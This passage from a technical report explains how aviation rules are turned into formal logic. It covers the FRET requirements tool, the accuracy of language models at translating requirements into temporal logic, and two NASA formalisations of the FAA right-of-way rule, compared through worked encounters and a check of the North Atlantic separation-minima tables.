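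In *From Formal Requirements to Highly Assured Software for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, NASA researchers Muñoz, Narkawicz and Dutle (2018) recommend higher-order logic, which is richer than these languages. They accept that computers can analyse restricted logics automatically, but argue that such logics can't express the complex requirements of unmanned aircraft, including those that involve the physical environment.

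Keeping clear of other traffic is the obvious example. Let s be the position of one aircraft relative to another and v its relative velocity. If neither changes course or speed, they stay at least a distance D apart for the next T seconds if:

for every t from 0 to T, ‖s + t·v‖ ≥ D

(The double bars mean length.) A proof has to cover every possible s and v, which a model checker can't do by going through states one by one. If the other aircraft may turn, the proof also has to cover every path it could fly. A path is a function from time to position, and higher-order logic allows statements about all such functions.

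In LTL, all of this shrinks to a single proposition such as "safeDistance". A road rule shows what can go wrong. German law requires drivers to keep far enough back to stop safely if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a decision-making system for automated cars, gives this formula for the distance:

distance = v²/2b − u²/2c + v·r

Here v and b are the speed and strongest braking of the car behind, u and c are those of the car ahead, and r is the reaction time. The formula compares where the two cars would stop.

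Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s, can brake at 8 m/s² and has a reaction time of one second. The car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at only 2 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of about −14 metres, which implies that any gap is safe, but cars 5 metres apart would collide within a second. The formula works if the car ahead can brake at least as hard as the car behind. An attempt to prove the formula safe for all values would reveal this condition, but a model checker given only "safeDistance" would not.

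Muñoz and colleagues accept that higher-order logic is harder to automate, but say it also lets engineers validate software that does a lot of numerical work and may make the result easier to certify.

The best argument for restricted logics is that they make it easier to repeat the work whenever a regulator amends the rules. An engineer can run the model checker again, and if a property fails, the checker produces a run of the system that violates it. When a proof in higher-order logic fails, someone with the right skills has to repair it. Many rules, such as those on permission to taxi, also involve no difficult geometry, so higher-order logic would not make them clearer.

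NASA uses both temporal logic and higher-order logic. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* describes a project that turns requirements in structured English into monitors, which are programs that watch for violations while a system runs. The monitors are for ICAROUS, NASA software for autonomous unmanned aircraft that Muñoz and colleagues also cite. It is sensible to write the duty in temporal logic and define words like "conflict" in higher-order logic, as long as both parts use the same definition.

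### Translating by hand

Researchers measure other methods against translation by experts, but experts make mistakes too. In the listing that Varanasi and colleagues published, at least three of the ten rules have the wrong meaning as printed. The tenth rule tells flyers to use a safety line to separate model aircraft from spectators. In code, it is:

violation_10 :- uses_established_safety_line.

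This penalises flyers who use the line instead of those who don't, because a "not" is missing. The sixth rule lacks one as well, so a flyer who follows the guidance on autopilots commits a violation. The ninth rule forbids flying within 25 feet of people, unless the flyer is taking off or landing or the competition regulations allow it. In the code, a flyer who is landing needs the competition exemption too. These may be slips in the listing that the working program doesn't share, but a computer wouldn't report them as errors.

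More careful translation takes a lot of work. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, needed correct formulas for 112 spacecraft requirements. Two annotators translated each requirement independently, experts discussed the disagreements, and a senior engineer reviewed all the results.

### Structured English: the taxiing rule in FRET

A program can do part of the translation if the engineer writes in a restricted form of English. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) takes sentences written in FRETish and translates them into logic. According to *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a FRETish sentence has up to seven fields in a fixed order: scope, condition, component, "shall", probability, timing and response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are required.

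The taxiing rule might go through the tool like this, with the formulas simplified:

1. The engineer rewrites the rule as "In onGround mode the aircraft shall until permitted satisfy !taxiing", where "!" means "not". The scope is "In onGround mode", the component is "the aircraft", the timing is "until permitted", and the response is "satisfy !taxiing". The sentence has no condition or probability.
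2. FRET looks up the template for this combination of fields. It has over 500 template keys, according to *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025).
3. FRET fills in the template, which gives: □ ( groundModeBegins → ( ¬taxiing W ( permitted ∨ ¬onGround ) ) ). The W is a weak "until": the aircraft doesn't taxi until it has permission or leaves the ground, and if neither happens, it never taxis.
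4. The engineer simulates a short history. The controller gives permission in minute 1 and cancels it in minute 3, and the aircraft starts to taxi in minute 4. The formula is still true, because the first permission ended the duty until the next time the aircraft is on the ground. No controller would accept that.
5. The engineer changes the timing to "always" and the response to "satisfy taxiing => permitted". FRET now generates □ ( onGround → ( taxiing → permitted ) ), which the aircraft breaks in minute 4.

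The weak "until" in step 3 matters because the strong version would require permission to arrive eventually. An aircraft that kept waiting for a controller who never replied would then violate the requirement. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) notes that FRET always uses the weak version.

FRET can then pass the requirements to other tools, including one that checks whether any system could satisfy them all. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes four case studies and how their requirements were later used for model checking, theorem proving and runtime monitoring.

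FRET reliably translates FRETish into logic, but the engineer still has to translate English into FRETish by hand, and the mistake about cancelled permission was made in that step. Some requirements don't fit FRETish, and users have had to invent auxiliary variables to express them. FRET also lets users file one requirement under another as its "child", but this only organizes the requirements, so a system that meets all the children may still fail the parent.

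### Language models as translators

A large language model can translate rules directly from their original English. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review, reports that a 2024 system, TR2MTL, used GPT-4 to translate traffic rules into temporal logic with about 73% accuracy.

Several newer studies give error rates, but none tested the Rules of the Air. The closest to aviation is work on spacecraft. Besides the 112 requirements already mentioned, the same group studied 79 requirements for a satellite program that finds the Sun (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*). *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) comes from an aeronautical university but uses 15 requirements from general software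 documents. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) covers road traffic, using 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. In all four studies, people judged whether the translations had the right meaning.

| Study | Test set and target language | Wrong, model with a simple prompt | Wrong, with the study's own method |
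|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (2025) | 112 spacecraft requirements, LTL | 56% (GPT-4o) | 12% |
| Ma and colleagues (2026) | 76 satellite requirements, LTL | 64% (GPT-4o) | 12% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 software requirements, LTL | 17% (GPT 5.2) to 37% (GPT 5-mini) | none |
| Zin and colleagues | 20 road rules, Prolog (a logic programming language) | 40% (GPT-4.1) | 25% |

The satellite row has 76 of the 79 requirements because experts found nothing to translate in the other three, which were general summaries. The automated system still produced formulas for those three.

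GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newer models that Newcomb and Ochoa tested made fewer mistakes. But those models translated different sentences, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the models. Current models may do better still, so the types of error are probably a better guide than the percentages.

Few of the errors are syntactic. In the 2025 spacecraft study, 89% of GPT-4o's formulas were well-formed LTL, but only 44% had the same meaning as the requirement. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 2 syntax errors, against 32 cases in which part of the requirement was missing and 23 in which the formula could be true even when the system violated the requirement. GPT-4o identified 98.5% of the basic propositions in the spacecraft requirements but often combined them incorrectly. Automatic scores for textual similarity can miss such errors, because replacing "always" with "eventually"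 changes only one symbol.

Exceptions caused particular trouble. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allowed a manual override except during two special conditions. A typical answer had this form, where X means "at the next step":

□ ( ( selected ∧ ¬condition1 ∧ ¬condition2 ) → X overridePermitted )

This permits the override when neither condition holds but doesn't forbid the override when one of them does, so a system that always allowed it would pass. Averaged over six models, 83% of first attempts at this requirement were wrong. Aviation rules often use "except" and "unless", so this failure matters more for them than the average suggests.

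Words about time also caused errors. A satellite requirement calls for an "immediate" switch to another navigation system when a signal has been missing for more than 12.8 seconds. An existing translation tool produced a formula that left out the 12.8 seconds and only required the switch to happen eventually. In the German road rules, Zin and colleagues found that the model turned "or" into "and". It also tended to turn rules such as "stop until the light turns green" into permanent bans, because Prolog has no built-in way to express "until". It translated vague terms such as "safe distance" into propositions without a number, which matches the law, since the law doesn't give one.

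The 12% error rate for the 112 spacecraft requirements also excludes requirements with explicit time limits, such as a response within five seconds, which were removed because LTL can't express them. Someone formalising instructions from air traffic control would need to express such limits.

Both spacecraft systems work somewhat like FRET. The language model sorts the requirement into a fixed structure, which an ordinary program turns into a formula. The satellite system also has a dictionary that links technical phrases to the variables in the software. With GPT-4o it got 67 of 76 requirements right, compared with 53 without the dictionary and 41 without the templates. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) reports a similar benefit from putting requirements into FRETish first, but gives no figures.

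Restricted English may not be enough by itself. When Zin and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the road rules in semi-structured English, the model still had to write the final code itself. It got 11 of 20 rules right, compared with 12 from the ordinary wording. The one-rule difference is too small to be meaningful, but there was no sign of improvement.

Asking a model several times for a formula helps only if somebody can recognise the right answer. With five attempts per requirement, Newcomb and Ochoa's models produced at least one correct formula for 87 to 93% of the requirements. An engineer can sort the candidates by trying each on short histories, as in the FRET example. For the override, the system could allow it in normal conditions in one history and during a special condition in another. A correct formula is true of the first history and false of the second, whereas the typical answer above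 is true of both.

### Answering questions about the rules

Some language models answer questions about regulations without producing any formal logic. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, 2026) describes one for European drone rules. It finds relevant passages in the official text, answers only from those passages and cites them. It is designed to be cautious when evidence is limited and to support human experts, who remain responsible for the decisions.

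An answer from such an assistant covers only the case that the user asked about. The assistant could give two users incompatible answers, and nobody would notice unless the users compared them. A formula covers every case at once, so a computer can search it for contradictions.

The assistant could still help with formalising, because a rule's meaning often depends on a heading (as with the left-turn rule) or a definition several pages away, which the assistant could find. If it misses one, the formula will lack a condition, so the engineer has to read the surrounding text as well.

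## Turning a right-of-way rule into mathematics

Section 91.113 of the American regulations has only a few sentences on what two ordinary aircraft should do when they meet. NASA researchers and their colleagues turned those sentences into mathematics in 2012 and again in 2022. Each group proved that its version never gives both aircraft the right-of-way, but the two versions assign right-of-way differently in some ordinary encounters.

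### The text

Three paragraphs of the section depend on where the aircraft are and how they are moving. In the Code of Federal Regulations they come to this:

- Converging, paragraph (d): when two aircraft of the same category converge at about the same altitude, the one on the other's right has the right-of-way, "except head-on, or nearly so".
- Approaching head-on, paragraph (e): when two aircraft approach head-on or nearly so, each pilot turns right.
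- Overtaking, paragraph (f): the slower aircraft in front has the right-of-way, and the pilot coming up behind turns right to pass well clear.

An aircraft with the right-of-way may continue. Under paragraph (b), the pilot of the other aircraft must give way and may not pass over, under or ahead of it unless well clear. Other paragraphs assign right-of-way by aircraft type or phase of flight. For example, a balloon has the right-of-way over every other category, and an aircraft on final approach has it over aircraft in flight. Neither group included these rules in its formal version of the section. The FAA has amended the section since 2022, but the wording of the rules on converging, head-on and overtaking aircraft is unchanged from what the researchers quoted.

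The text does not define "converging", "nearly" or "overtaking", yet its three paragraphs require different actions. An aircraft approaching from the right may continue if it counts as converging but must give way if it counts as overtaking. If the meeting counts as head-on, both pilots must turn. Most of the work of formalising the rule is in drawing the boundaries between these cases.

### A first attempt and its contradiction

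The 2012 version is by Narkawicz, Muñoz and Maddalon, in *A Mathematical Analysis of Air Traffic Priority Rules*. They treat each aircraft as a point with a position and a velocity. Call A's position a and its velocity u, and call B's position b and its velocity w. To find out which side B is on, turn A's velocity 90 degrees clockwise, so that it points out along the right wing. If u is (x, y), the turned velocity, written u⊥, is (y, −x). B is on A's right if:

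(b − a) · u⊥ > 0

The dot means multiplying the first numbers of the two vectors together, multiplying the second numbers together, and adding the results. For an aircraft flying north at 100 knots, u is (0, 100) and u⊥ is (100, 0), which points east. Anything further east than the aircraft therefore gives a positive result.

Narkawicz and colleagues first defined an aircraft as having the right-of-way if it was on the other's right or if the other was overtaking it. They proved that this definition sometimes gives both aircraft the right-of-way, although it sounds like a fair summary of the regulation. Suppose A is flying north. B is ahead of it and slightly to its right, flying south-east, and has just crossed A's path. B is on A's right, and A is also on B's right. The two are still getting closer, so under the wording of paragraph (d) each may continue. The researchers remark that the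 regulation leaves it unclear which aircraft should have the right-of-way. The contradiction came from the regulation's text, so it can arise without a programming mistake.

They considered two repairs. One was to withhold the right-of-way from any aircraft that has the other on its right, but then neither aircraft has it in a large set of situations. They preferred to go back in time to the moment before either aircraft had crossed the other's path, when exactly one of them was on the other's right, and to keep that answer. The condition for B to have been on A's right turns out to be very short:

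u · w⊥ > 0

This version no longer uses the aircraft's positions, because if B is moving from right to left as A sees it, B must have come from the right, wherever it is now. With this change the researchers could prove that the two aircraft never both have the right-of-way. They describe the result as a relatively simple formalisation that illustrates a method for analysing such rules, including new ones for aircraft that keep themselves apart without a controller.

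### The 2022 definitions

Carreño and colleagues wanted a version closer to how pilots and controllers use the words. They say they tried only to interpret the regulation faithfully, not to extend or improve it. They wrote it in PVS, the theorem prover that NASA uses, as a chain of 20 definitions. The main ones follow in order.

1. **Quadrants.** An aircraft's direction of travel and the line across its wings divide the sky around it into four quarters: ahead right (Q1), ahead left (Q2), behind left (Q3) and behind right (Q4). B is ahead of A if (b − a) · u is positive and behind it if the result is negative. The definitions assign each dividing line to one of the quarters, so B is always in exactly one of them.
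2. **Time to closest approach.** Let s be a − b, the position of A relative to B, and let v be u − w, its relative velocity. If neither aircraft turns or changes speed, they are closest at time t = −(s · v) / (v · v). A negative t means that they have already passed their closest point. If the two velocities are identical the distance never changes, and t is set to zero.
3. **Horizontal miss distance.** This is how far apart they will be at that moment: ‖s + t·v‖.
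4. **Crossed or not crossed.** Extend A's direction of travel into a straight line. B is going to cross the line if it is on A's right and moving from right to left, or on A's left and moving from left to right. If it is moving the other way, it has already crossed. For a pair of aircraft whose tracks are not parallel, either neither has crossed the other's line, or one has, or both have.
5. **Converging.** Each aircraft is ahead of the other, in Q1 or Q2, and the horizontal miss distance is less than a threshold, δC.
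6. **Head-on, or nearly so.** The aircraft are converging, and their tracks differ by 180 degrees, give or take a threshold angle, θH.
7. **Overtaking.** A is overtaking B if B is ahead of A, A is behind B, and the horizontal miss distance is less than a third threshold, δO.
8. **Right-of-way.** B has the right-of-way over A if A is overtaking B. B also has it if the two are converging but not head-on, B is on A's right, and neither has crossed the other's line.

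If each aircraft is behind the other, they are diverging and the rules do not apply.

Carreño and colleagues give no values for the three thresholds. To show why miss distance needs a limit, they give the example of an aircraft over the Mediterranean whose path crosses that of another over Australia. The distance between them may be shrinking, but no controller would call them converging. The right limit depends on the type of operation, since a distance that is uncomfortably close for two airliners may be very large for two survey drones.

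The choice of θH also affects what the aircraft must do. If two tracks differ by 160 degrees and θH is 15, one aircraft continues and the other gives way. If θH is 25, both must turn right. θH replaces the regulation's "nearly" with a number, but someone still has to choose that number. The definitions describe a flat plane and assume that the aircraft are at "approximately the same altitude", so whoever uses them must also choose a fourth number, the largest altitude difference that counts as approximately the same.

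### Two encounters worked through

The following positions are in nautical miles and the speeds in knots, with x pointing east and y north.

In the first encounter, A is at (0, 0) flying north with velocity (0, 100). B is at (3, 3) flying west with velocity (−100, 0). The relative position and velocity are:

s = (0, 0) − (3, 3) = (−3, −3)

v = (0, 100) − (−100, 0) = (100, 100)

These give s · v = −600 and v · v = 20,000, so t is 0.03 hours, or 108 seconds. The miss distance is the length of (−3, −3) + 0.03 × (100, 100), which is zero. If neither aircraft turns, they collide 3 miles north of where A started.

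B is ahead of A and to its right, since (3, 3) · (0, 100) and (3, 3) · (100, 0) are both 300. A is ahead of B and to its left. The two aircraft are converging for any δC above zero. Their tracks are at right angles, so no sensible θH makes this a head-on meeting. Neither has crossed the other's line, and B is on A's right, so B has the right-of-way and A must give way. The 2012 formula gives the same answer, because u · w⊥ = (0, 100) · (0, 100) = 10,000, which is positive.

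In the second encounter, A is a slow aircraft at (0, 0) with velocity (0, 80). B is a faster aircraft at (1, −2), behind A and to its right, with velocity (−20, 120).

s = (0, 0) − (1, −2) = (−1, 2)

v = (0, 80) − (−20, 120) = (20, −40)

Now s · v is −100 and v · v is 2,000, so t is 0.05 hours, or 180 seconds. The miss distance is again zero, so the aircraft would collide at (0, 4).

This time the quadrants differ. B is behind A, because (1, −2) · (0, 80) is −160, and A is ahead of B, because (−1, 2) · (−20, 120) is 260. B is therefore overtaking A, so A has the right-of-way under the 2022 definitions.

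The 2012 version gives B the right of way. Under that version, an aircraft counts as overtaking only if it is exactly behind the other and flying in exactly the same direction. B is off to one side, and its track differs from A's by about 9 degrees, so B does not count as overtaking. The remaining test is whether B was on A's right. Here u · w⊥ = (0, 80) · (120, 20) = 1,600, which is positive, so B came from A's right and may continue. A's pilot would have to avoid a faster aircraft approaching from behind and to the right, while B's pilot, who can see A ahead, may carry straight on.

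Paragraph (f) can't mean that. ICAO's Annex 2 does define overtaking, as approaching another aircraft from behind at an angle of less than 70 degrees to the line running straight back from its tail. B is about 27 degrees from that line, so it is also overtaking by ICAO's definition.

### Four objections to the earlier version

Carreño and colleagues raise this type of case as one of four objections to the 2012 definition of right-of-way. Narkawicz and colleagues had noticed the symptom ten years earlier, reporting that when one aircraft is overtaking another, a tiny change in the data can give the right-of-way to the wrong one.

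Head-on meetings have a similar problem. The 2012 version counts a meeting as head-on only if the two aircraft are on the same line with exactly opposite tracks, which never quite happens in practice. Suppose two aircraft are on a collision course at equal speeds, with A flying due north and B on a track of 181 degrees. The formula gives B the right-of-way, but if B's track were 179 degrees, it would give A the right-of-way. The regulation requires both pilots to turn right in either case. The error could also be dangerous, because two computers that measured the tracks with slightly different errors could each allow their own aircraft to continue. The 2022 version avoids this with θH, provided that θH is at least about a degree.

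Another objection to the 2012 version concerns what happens after a crossing. If B approaches from A's right and A passes in front of it, A must still give way to B, even though B is now mostly or completely out of A's field of view. In the 2022 version, the right-of-way from paragraph (d) ends as soon as one aircraft has crossed the other's line. If B is now behind A and their paths still pass close together, B counts as overtaking and must give way.

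This is more realistic about what a pilot can see, but it lets an aircraft that ought to give way escape the duty by hurrying across in front of the other. Paragraph (b) forbids passing ahead unless well clear, but the definition of right-of-way alone would not prevent a machine from doing so.

The remaining objection is that the 2012 version gives one aircraft the right-of-way even when the two are flying apart. The formula no longer uses the aircraft's positions, so it produces an answer for any two tracks that are not parallel. This is the easiest of the four objections to answer. Narkawicz and colleagues had already defined when the distance between two aircraft is shrinking, and they limit their claim that exactly one aircraft has the right-of-way to aircraft that are converging in that sense. They left this condition out of the final formula.

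The 2022 definitions, as printed, have a fault of the same type. Suppose a fast aircraft is flying north at 120 knots, and a slow one is 5 miles directly behind it, also flying north, at 80 knots. They are getting further apart, and their time to closest approach is −450 seconds, because at constant velocity they would have been in the same place 450 seconds ago. The horizontal miss distance is their distance at that past moment, which is zero and so below any positive threshold. Since the fast aircraft is also ahead of the slow one, and the slow one is behind it, the slow aircraft is overtaking the fast one by definition. Its pilot ought therefore to turn right to pass well clear, even though the slow aircraft is falling further behind.

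The 2012 definition of overtaking doesn't compare speeds either. An engineer could repair both by adding the condition that t is greater than zero. (The 2022 definition of converging does not need it, since two aircraft that are each ahead of the other can't be moving apart.)

### What the theorems establish

Carreño and colleagues used PVS to prove six theorems about their definitions. The most important, a consistency result, is that two aircraft never both have the right-of-way, for any positions, speeds, directions and thresholds.

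The reasoning is short enough to follow without a computer. There are three ways in which both aircraft could have the right-of-way.

- Each is overtaking the other. Then each would have to be both ahead of the other and behind it, which is impossible. The paper proves this as a separate theorem.
- One has the right-of-way because the other is overtaking it, and the other has it because the two are converging. Overtaking requires one aircraft to be behind the other, and converging requires each to be ahead, so these can't both hold.
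- Each has it because the two are converging and it is on the other's right. But the definition also requires that neither has crossed the other's line, and another theorem states that in that case exactly one of them is on the other's right.

A fourth theorem covers the situation in which the first attempt, in 2012, failed. After one aircraft has crossed the other's line but before the other has crossed its line, either each is on the other's right or each is on the other's left. Carreño and colleagues conclude that neither should have the right-of-way under paragraph (d). Another theorem shows that if two aircraft on non-parallel tracks are each in the other's front right quarter, at least one of them got there from the other's front left quarter, so one of them had the right-of-way before the crossing.

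The awareness theorem states that when two aircraft are converging and not head-on, a pilot needs only two facts to decide who has the right-of-way: whether either aircraft has crossed the other's line, and whether the traffic is on the right. A pilot can judge both by eye. But the theorem follows almost directly from the definition of right-of-way, and it assumes the pilot already knows that the aircraft are converging. A computer needs both velocities, the miss distance and a value for δC to establish that, so the theorem saves it less work than it seems to.

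The theorems also say nothing about several situations that a real aircraft would meet.

The definitions apply only when both aircraft are moving. If A approaches a hovering helicopter, the helicopter has no direction of travel, so the definitions can't determine whether A is meeting it head-on or overtaking it. Carreño and colleagues assume that the general duty to see and avoid applies and that neither aircraft has the right-of-way. That may be acceptable for aeroplanes, which can't stop in the air, but many small drones hover for much of a flight.

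"Ahead" and "right" are also relative to the aircraft's direction of movement, not to its nose. An aircraft pointing north with an airspeed of 60 knots in a 70-knot headwind drifts south at 10 knots. The formula treats south as ahead, so traffic off the pilot's right wing counts as on the left. The paper mentions both such winds and helicopters that fly sideways, but it doesn't adjust the definitions for them.

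The formalisation leaves out the vertical dimension because paragraphs (e) and (f) mention only turns. A pilot might avoid a collision more easily by climbing, but neither the text nor the formalisation specifies which aircraft should climb. The rules also cover only pairs of aircraft, so they do not specify what an aircraft should do if it has the right-of-way over one neighbour and must give way to another.

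Like the drone-corridor rules, the definitions specify which aircraft must give way but not when it must turn or how far. Carreño and colleagues call their main theorem "Safety", but it doesn't rule out a collision between aircraft that obey the definitions.

### When the two aircraft have different data

The main theorem also assumes that both aircraft use the same position and velocity data. In practice, each has its own sensors, and their readings will differ slightly.

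Suppose A is at (0, 0) with velocity (0, 100), and B is 2 miles to the east, level with A's right wing, with velocity (−50, 100). They will collide in 144 seconds. A's sensors place B about 300 feet too far back, so A's computer puts B in the quarter behind A's right wing. By the 2022 definitions B is then overtaking, and A may continue. B's sensors have the opposite error, so B's computer puts B about 300 feet ahead of A's wing line. The aircraft are then converging with B on the right, so B may continue too. Both computers have applied the rules correctly to the positions they measured, so this result does not contradict the theorem. Repeating the calculation every second would not help unless the errors changed, because both aircraft are flying north at the same rate and B stays level with A's wing until they collide.

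With the 2012 formula, both computers would give B the right-of-way in this encounter. The formula depends only on the two directions, which differ by about 27 degrees, so a 300-foot error in position has no effect on it. Each version has a different boundary at which small errors matter, and for the 2012 formula it is where the tracks are almost parallel or almost opposite.

Narkawicz and colleagues proved that every such rule has a boundary of this sort. They call a rule stable, in the strict sense, if small differences in the data never change the outcome that exactly one aircraft has the right-of-way. No rule can be stable in this sense and also always give the right-of-way to exactly one aircraft. Suppose an encounter changes gradually until A and B have swapped positions and velocities. If A had the right-of-way at the start, B must have it at the end, so the answer changes at some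 point. Near that point, two computers with slightly different data can reach opposite answers.

The solution is to accept a zone in which neither aircraft has the right-of-way and both manoeuvre. Narkawicz and colleagues designed an alternative rule that includes such a zone. If one aircraft is climbing and the other is level or descending, the one with the lower vertical speed has the right-of-way. If both are in level flight, a computer uses their predicted positions shortly before their closest approach to calculate how fast each is moving towards the other. The one approaching more slowly has the right-of-way, but if the two speeds are close, neither has it. The researchers proved that this rule never gives both aircraft the right-of-way and that it tolerates small errors. However, the rule is not law, and they state that it does not agree with paragraph (d).

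Carreño and colleagues left stability for future work. It is probably the most urgent gap for anyone who wants to use their definitions on an aircraft.

### Proof and interpretation

Three sets of definitions now come with a proof that two aircraft never both have the right-of-way. The table shows which aircraft has the right-of-way in three encounters, all in level flight and on a collision course. The entries are for small thresholds, with θH at least one degree.

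| Encounter | 2012 reading of the regulation | 2012 alternative rule | 2022 reading of the regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B crosses from A's right at equal speed (first encounter) | B | Neither | B |
| Fast B comes up behind slow A, from the right (second encounter) | B | A | A |
| Nearly head-on at equal speed, with B's track at 181 degrees | B | Neither | Neither, and both turn right |

No two columns are the same, even though the first and third are meant to express the same three paragraphs of a regulation. As far as anyone knows, the proofs are all correct, but each is about its own definitions, so they don't help in choosing between the columns.

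The main theorem of 2022 holds for all thresholds, including those that make the rule useless. If δC and δO are zero, for example, no distance is below the threshold, so no aircraft is ever converging or overtaking, and none ever has the right-of-way. The theorem also holds with or without the repair that stops a slow aircraft from counting as overtaking a fast one. Checking the proof would therefore not have revealed that mistake, though a single worked example does.

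The reasons for preferring the 2022 version must therefore come from elsewhere. For the second encounter, the wording of paragraph (f) is reason enough. For nearly head-on meetings, the regulation includes the phrase "or nearly so", which the 2012 definition leaves out. The meaning of "converging" is harder to settle from the text, and for that Carreño and colleagues rely on aviation experts. Their references list personal communications with only two people, both in March 2021, but the view that aircraft passing a thousand miles apart are not converging needs little expert support.

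A harder case is an aircraft that approaches from A's right and slightly behind the wing, say 80 degrees from the line of A's tail. The 2022 definitions count everything behind the wing line as overtaking, so A has the right-of-way. Under ICAO's limit of 70 degrees, the same aircraft is converging, and since it is on the right, it may continue. The American text gives no angle. Either answer can fit in a consistent set of rules, but if the two aircraft used different answers, both would continue or both would give way, so someone with authority over the rule has to choose one.

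The proof attempts were still worth making. Paragraph (d) had been in use for decades before an attempt to prove something simple about it showed that two aircraft can each be on the other's right. Because the researchers wrote their interpretations as formulas, others could also test them on particular encounters and say exactly where they disagreed, which is hard to do with a word like "nearly".

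### The planned virtual pilot

Carreño and colleagues intended their definitions for a virtual pilot that follows the rules, first in simulations and possibly later in autonomous vehicles. There is little sign that anyone has published such a pilot. NASA's list of its work with PVS has entries up to 2024 but no later paper on the right-of-way rules.

A simpler virtual pilot appeared at about the same time in *Assistive Detect and Avoid for Pilots in the Cockpit* (Carreño, Masci and Consiglio, 2022), which simulated head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters between light aircraft. In every encounter, the aircraft would not have stayed well clear of each other if nobody had acted. The virtual pilot made an evasive manoeuvre once it had seen the other aircraft or a cockpit display had detected it. The paper describes no step in which the virtual pilot works out who has the right-of-way.

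Even so, the results suggest that a perfect definition of who must give way is of little use to a pilot who sees the other aircraft too late. In visibility of 20 miles, a pilot without a display stayed well clear in 77% of overtaking encounters, but in only 8% of crossing ones and fewer than 1% of head-on ones. With NASA's prototype display, at the setting that gave the better results, the figure was 100% for all three. NASA's researchers have also worked on displays of this kind for urban air mobility, which means short flights over cities. *Assistive Detect and Avoid Technology in Urban Air Mobility Environments*, by Chamberlain, Consiglio and colleagues, considers them as an aid to a pilot on board, who still has to apply the right-of-way rules.

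## Checking the rules for contradictions and missing cases

The right-of-way paragraphs that Carreño and colleagues formalised are only a few sentences long, so a person with a theorem prover can work through every case. Other aviation documents have dozens of conditions and many exceptions, so engineers check formal versions of them with programs that search for situations where two rules conflict or no rule applies.

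In *Formalization and Analysis of the Separation Minima for Aircraft*, Day, Joyce and Pelletier (1997) checked the separation minima for the North Atlantic. They started from a document that Transport Canada had published for ICAO's regional planning group and that took effect in December 1992. Air traffic specialists from the countries around the ocean had already scrutinised it, and most of them maintained and used software that applied its rules.

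### Problems that appeared during the writing

To help software developers, somebody had already rewritten the document's English and diagrams as pseudo-code, a list of steps in the style of a computer program. Day, a computer scientist, turned the pseudo-code into tables. Pelletier, the group's air traffic expert, read one paragraph about the notation and corrected the tables himself. The finished specification had 15 tables, 16 definitions in logic and 47 primitives, which are terms it uses but doesn't define, such as "is supersonic".

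The group found problems before it ran any check. The pseudo-code gave many minima but never stated when two aircraft count as separated. Controllers know that aircraft need to meet the minimum in only one dimension, which can be vertical (in feet), lateral (in miles or degrees of latitude) or longitudinal (in minutes of flying time). A programmer who required all three would reject two aircraft that cross the ocean one above the other, however large the vertical distance.

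Writing down this definition also showed that the pseudo-code had not properly distinguished aircraft flying in the same direction from aircraft flying in opposite directions. Two aircraft flying in the same direction need a minimum number of minutes between them. No such minimum makes sense for two aircraft approaching each other, because they will meet, so they need vertical or lateral separation for a period around the time when they pass. *Automatically Generated Test Frames from an S Specification of Separation Minima* (Donat, 1998) gives a formal text in which this period usually runs from 15 minutes before the estimated passing time to 15 minutes after it. If both aircraft have reported over a common point, it runs from the passing time to 10 minutes later.

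Special minima apply in connection with MNPS airspace, which is oceanic airspace where aircraft must meet a Minimum Navigation Performance Specification. One condition ambiguously required a portion of both aircraft's routes to be "within OR above OR below MNPS airspace". When one route passes through that airspace and the other passes above it, the condition fails if both routes must be in the same position, but holds if each can be in any of the three. Pelletier clarified that the second reading is correct.

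### Working through one table

The vertical separation table is small enough to check by hand. Flight levels are heights in hundreds of feet, so flight level 280 is about 28,000 feet.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight level of A | 280 or below | any | above 450 | above 450 | |
| Flight level of B | any | 280 or below | above 450 | above 450 | |
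| A is supersonic | any | any | yes | any | |
| B is supersonic | any | any | any | yes | |
| Feet required | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

A column applies if all its entries hold, and the default applies if no other column does.

The table has no contradictions, because no two columns with different results can apply at once. Column 1 applies only when A is at or below 280, and columns 3 and 4 only when A is above 450, so column 1 can't overlap with either of them. Column 2 can't either, because the same limits apply to the height of B. Columns 1 and 2 can overlap, for instance when both aircraft are at 250, but both give 1,000 feet. Columns 3 and 4 overlap when both aircraft are supersonic, and both give 4,000 feet.

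To look for gaps, we can sort the situations by height. A level is low if it is 280 or below, middle if it is above 280 but no higher than 450, and high if it is above 450.

| | B low | B middle | B high |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A middle | 1,000 | default | default |
| A high | 1,000 | default | 4,000 if either is supersonic, otherwise default |

The default covers four kinds of situation. Fusion, the program Day built, lists the same four. A check like this took about a second on an ordinary computer of the time.

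The table has a default, so it gives an answer in every situation and is literally complete. But the default makes it impossible to tell a deliberate answer from an oversight. Suppose A is supersonic at level 470 and B is an ordinary jet at level 440. B is in the middle range, so the default requires 2,000 feet, and their 3,000 feet of separation is enough. If both aircraft were 2,000 feet higher, column 3 would apply and the same 3,000 feet would be too little. This difference may be deliberate, or the rule may have been written without considering a supersonic aircraft just above the boundary with another aircraft just below it.

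Fusion can't determine which, so it prints the default cases for an expert to review. One table of eight rows and six columns had 50 of them. Day and colleagues suggest that the expert give each reviewed case its own column, so that the default gradually covers fewer cases. The number remaining is then a rough measure of how finished the specification is.

### False alarms

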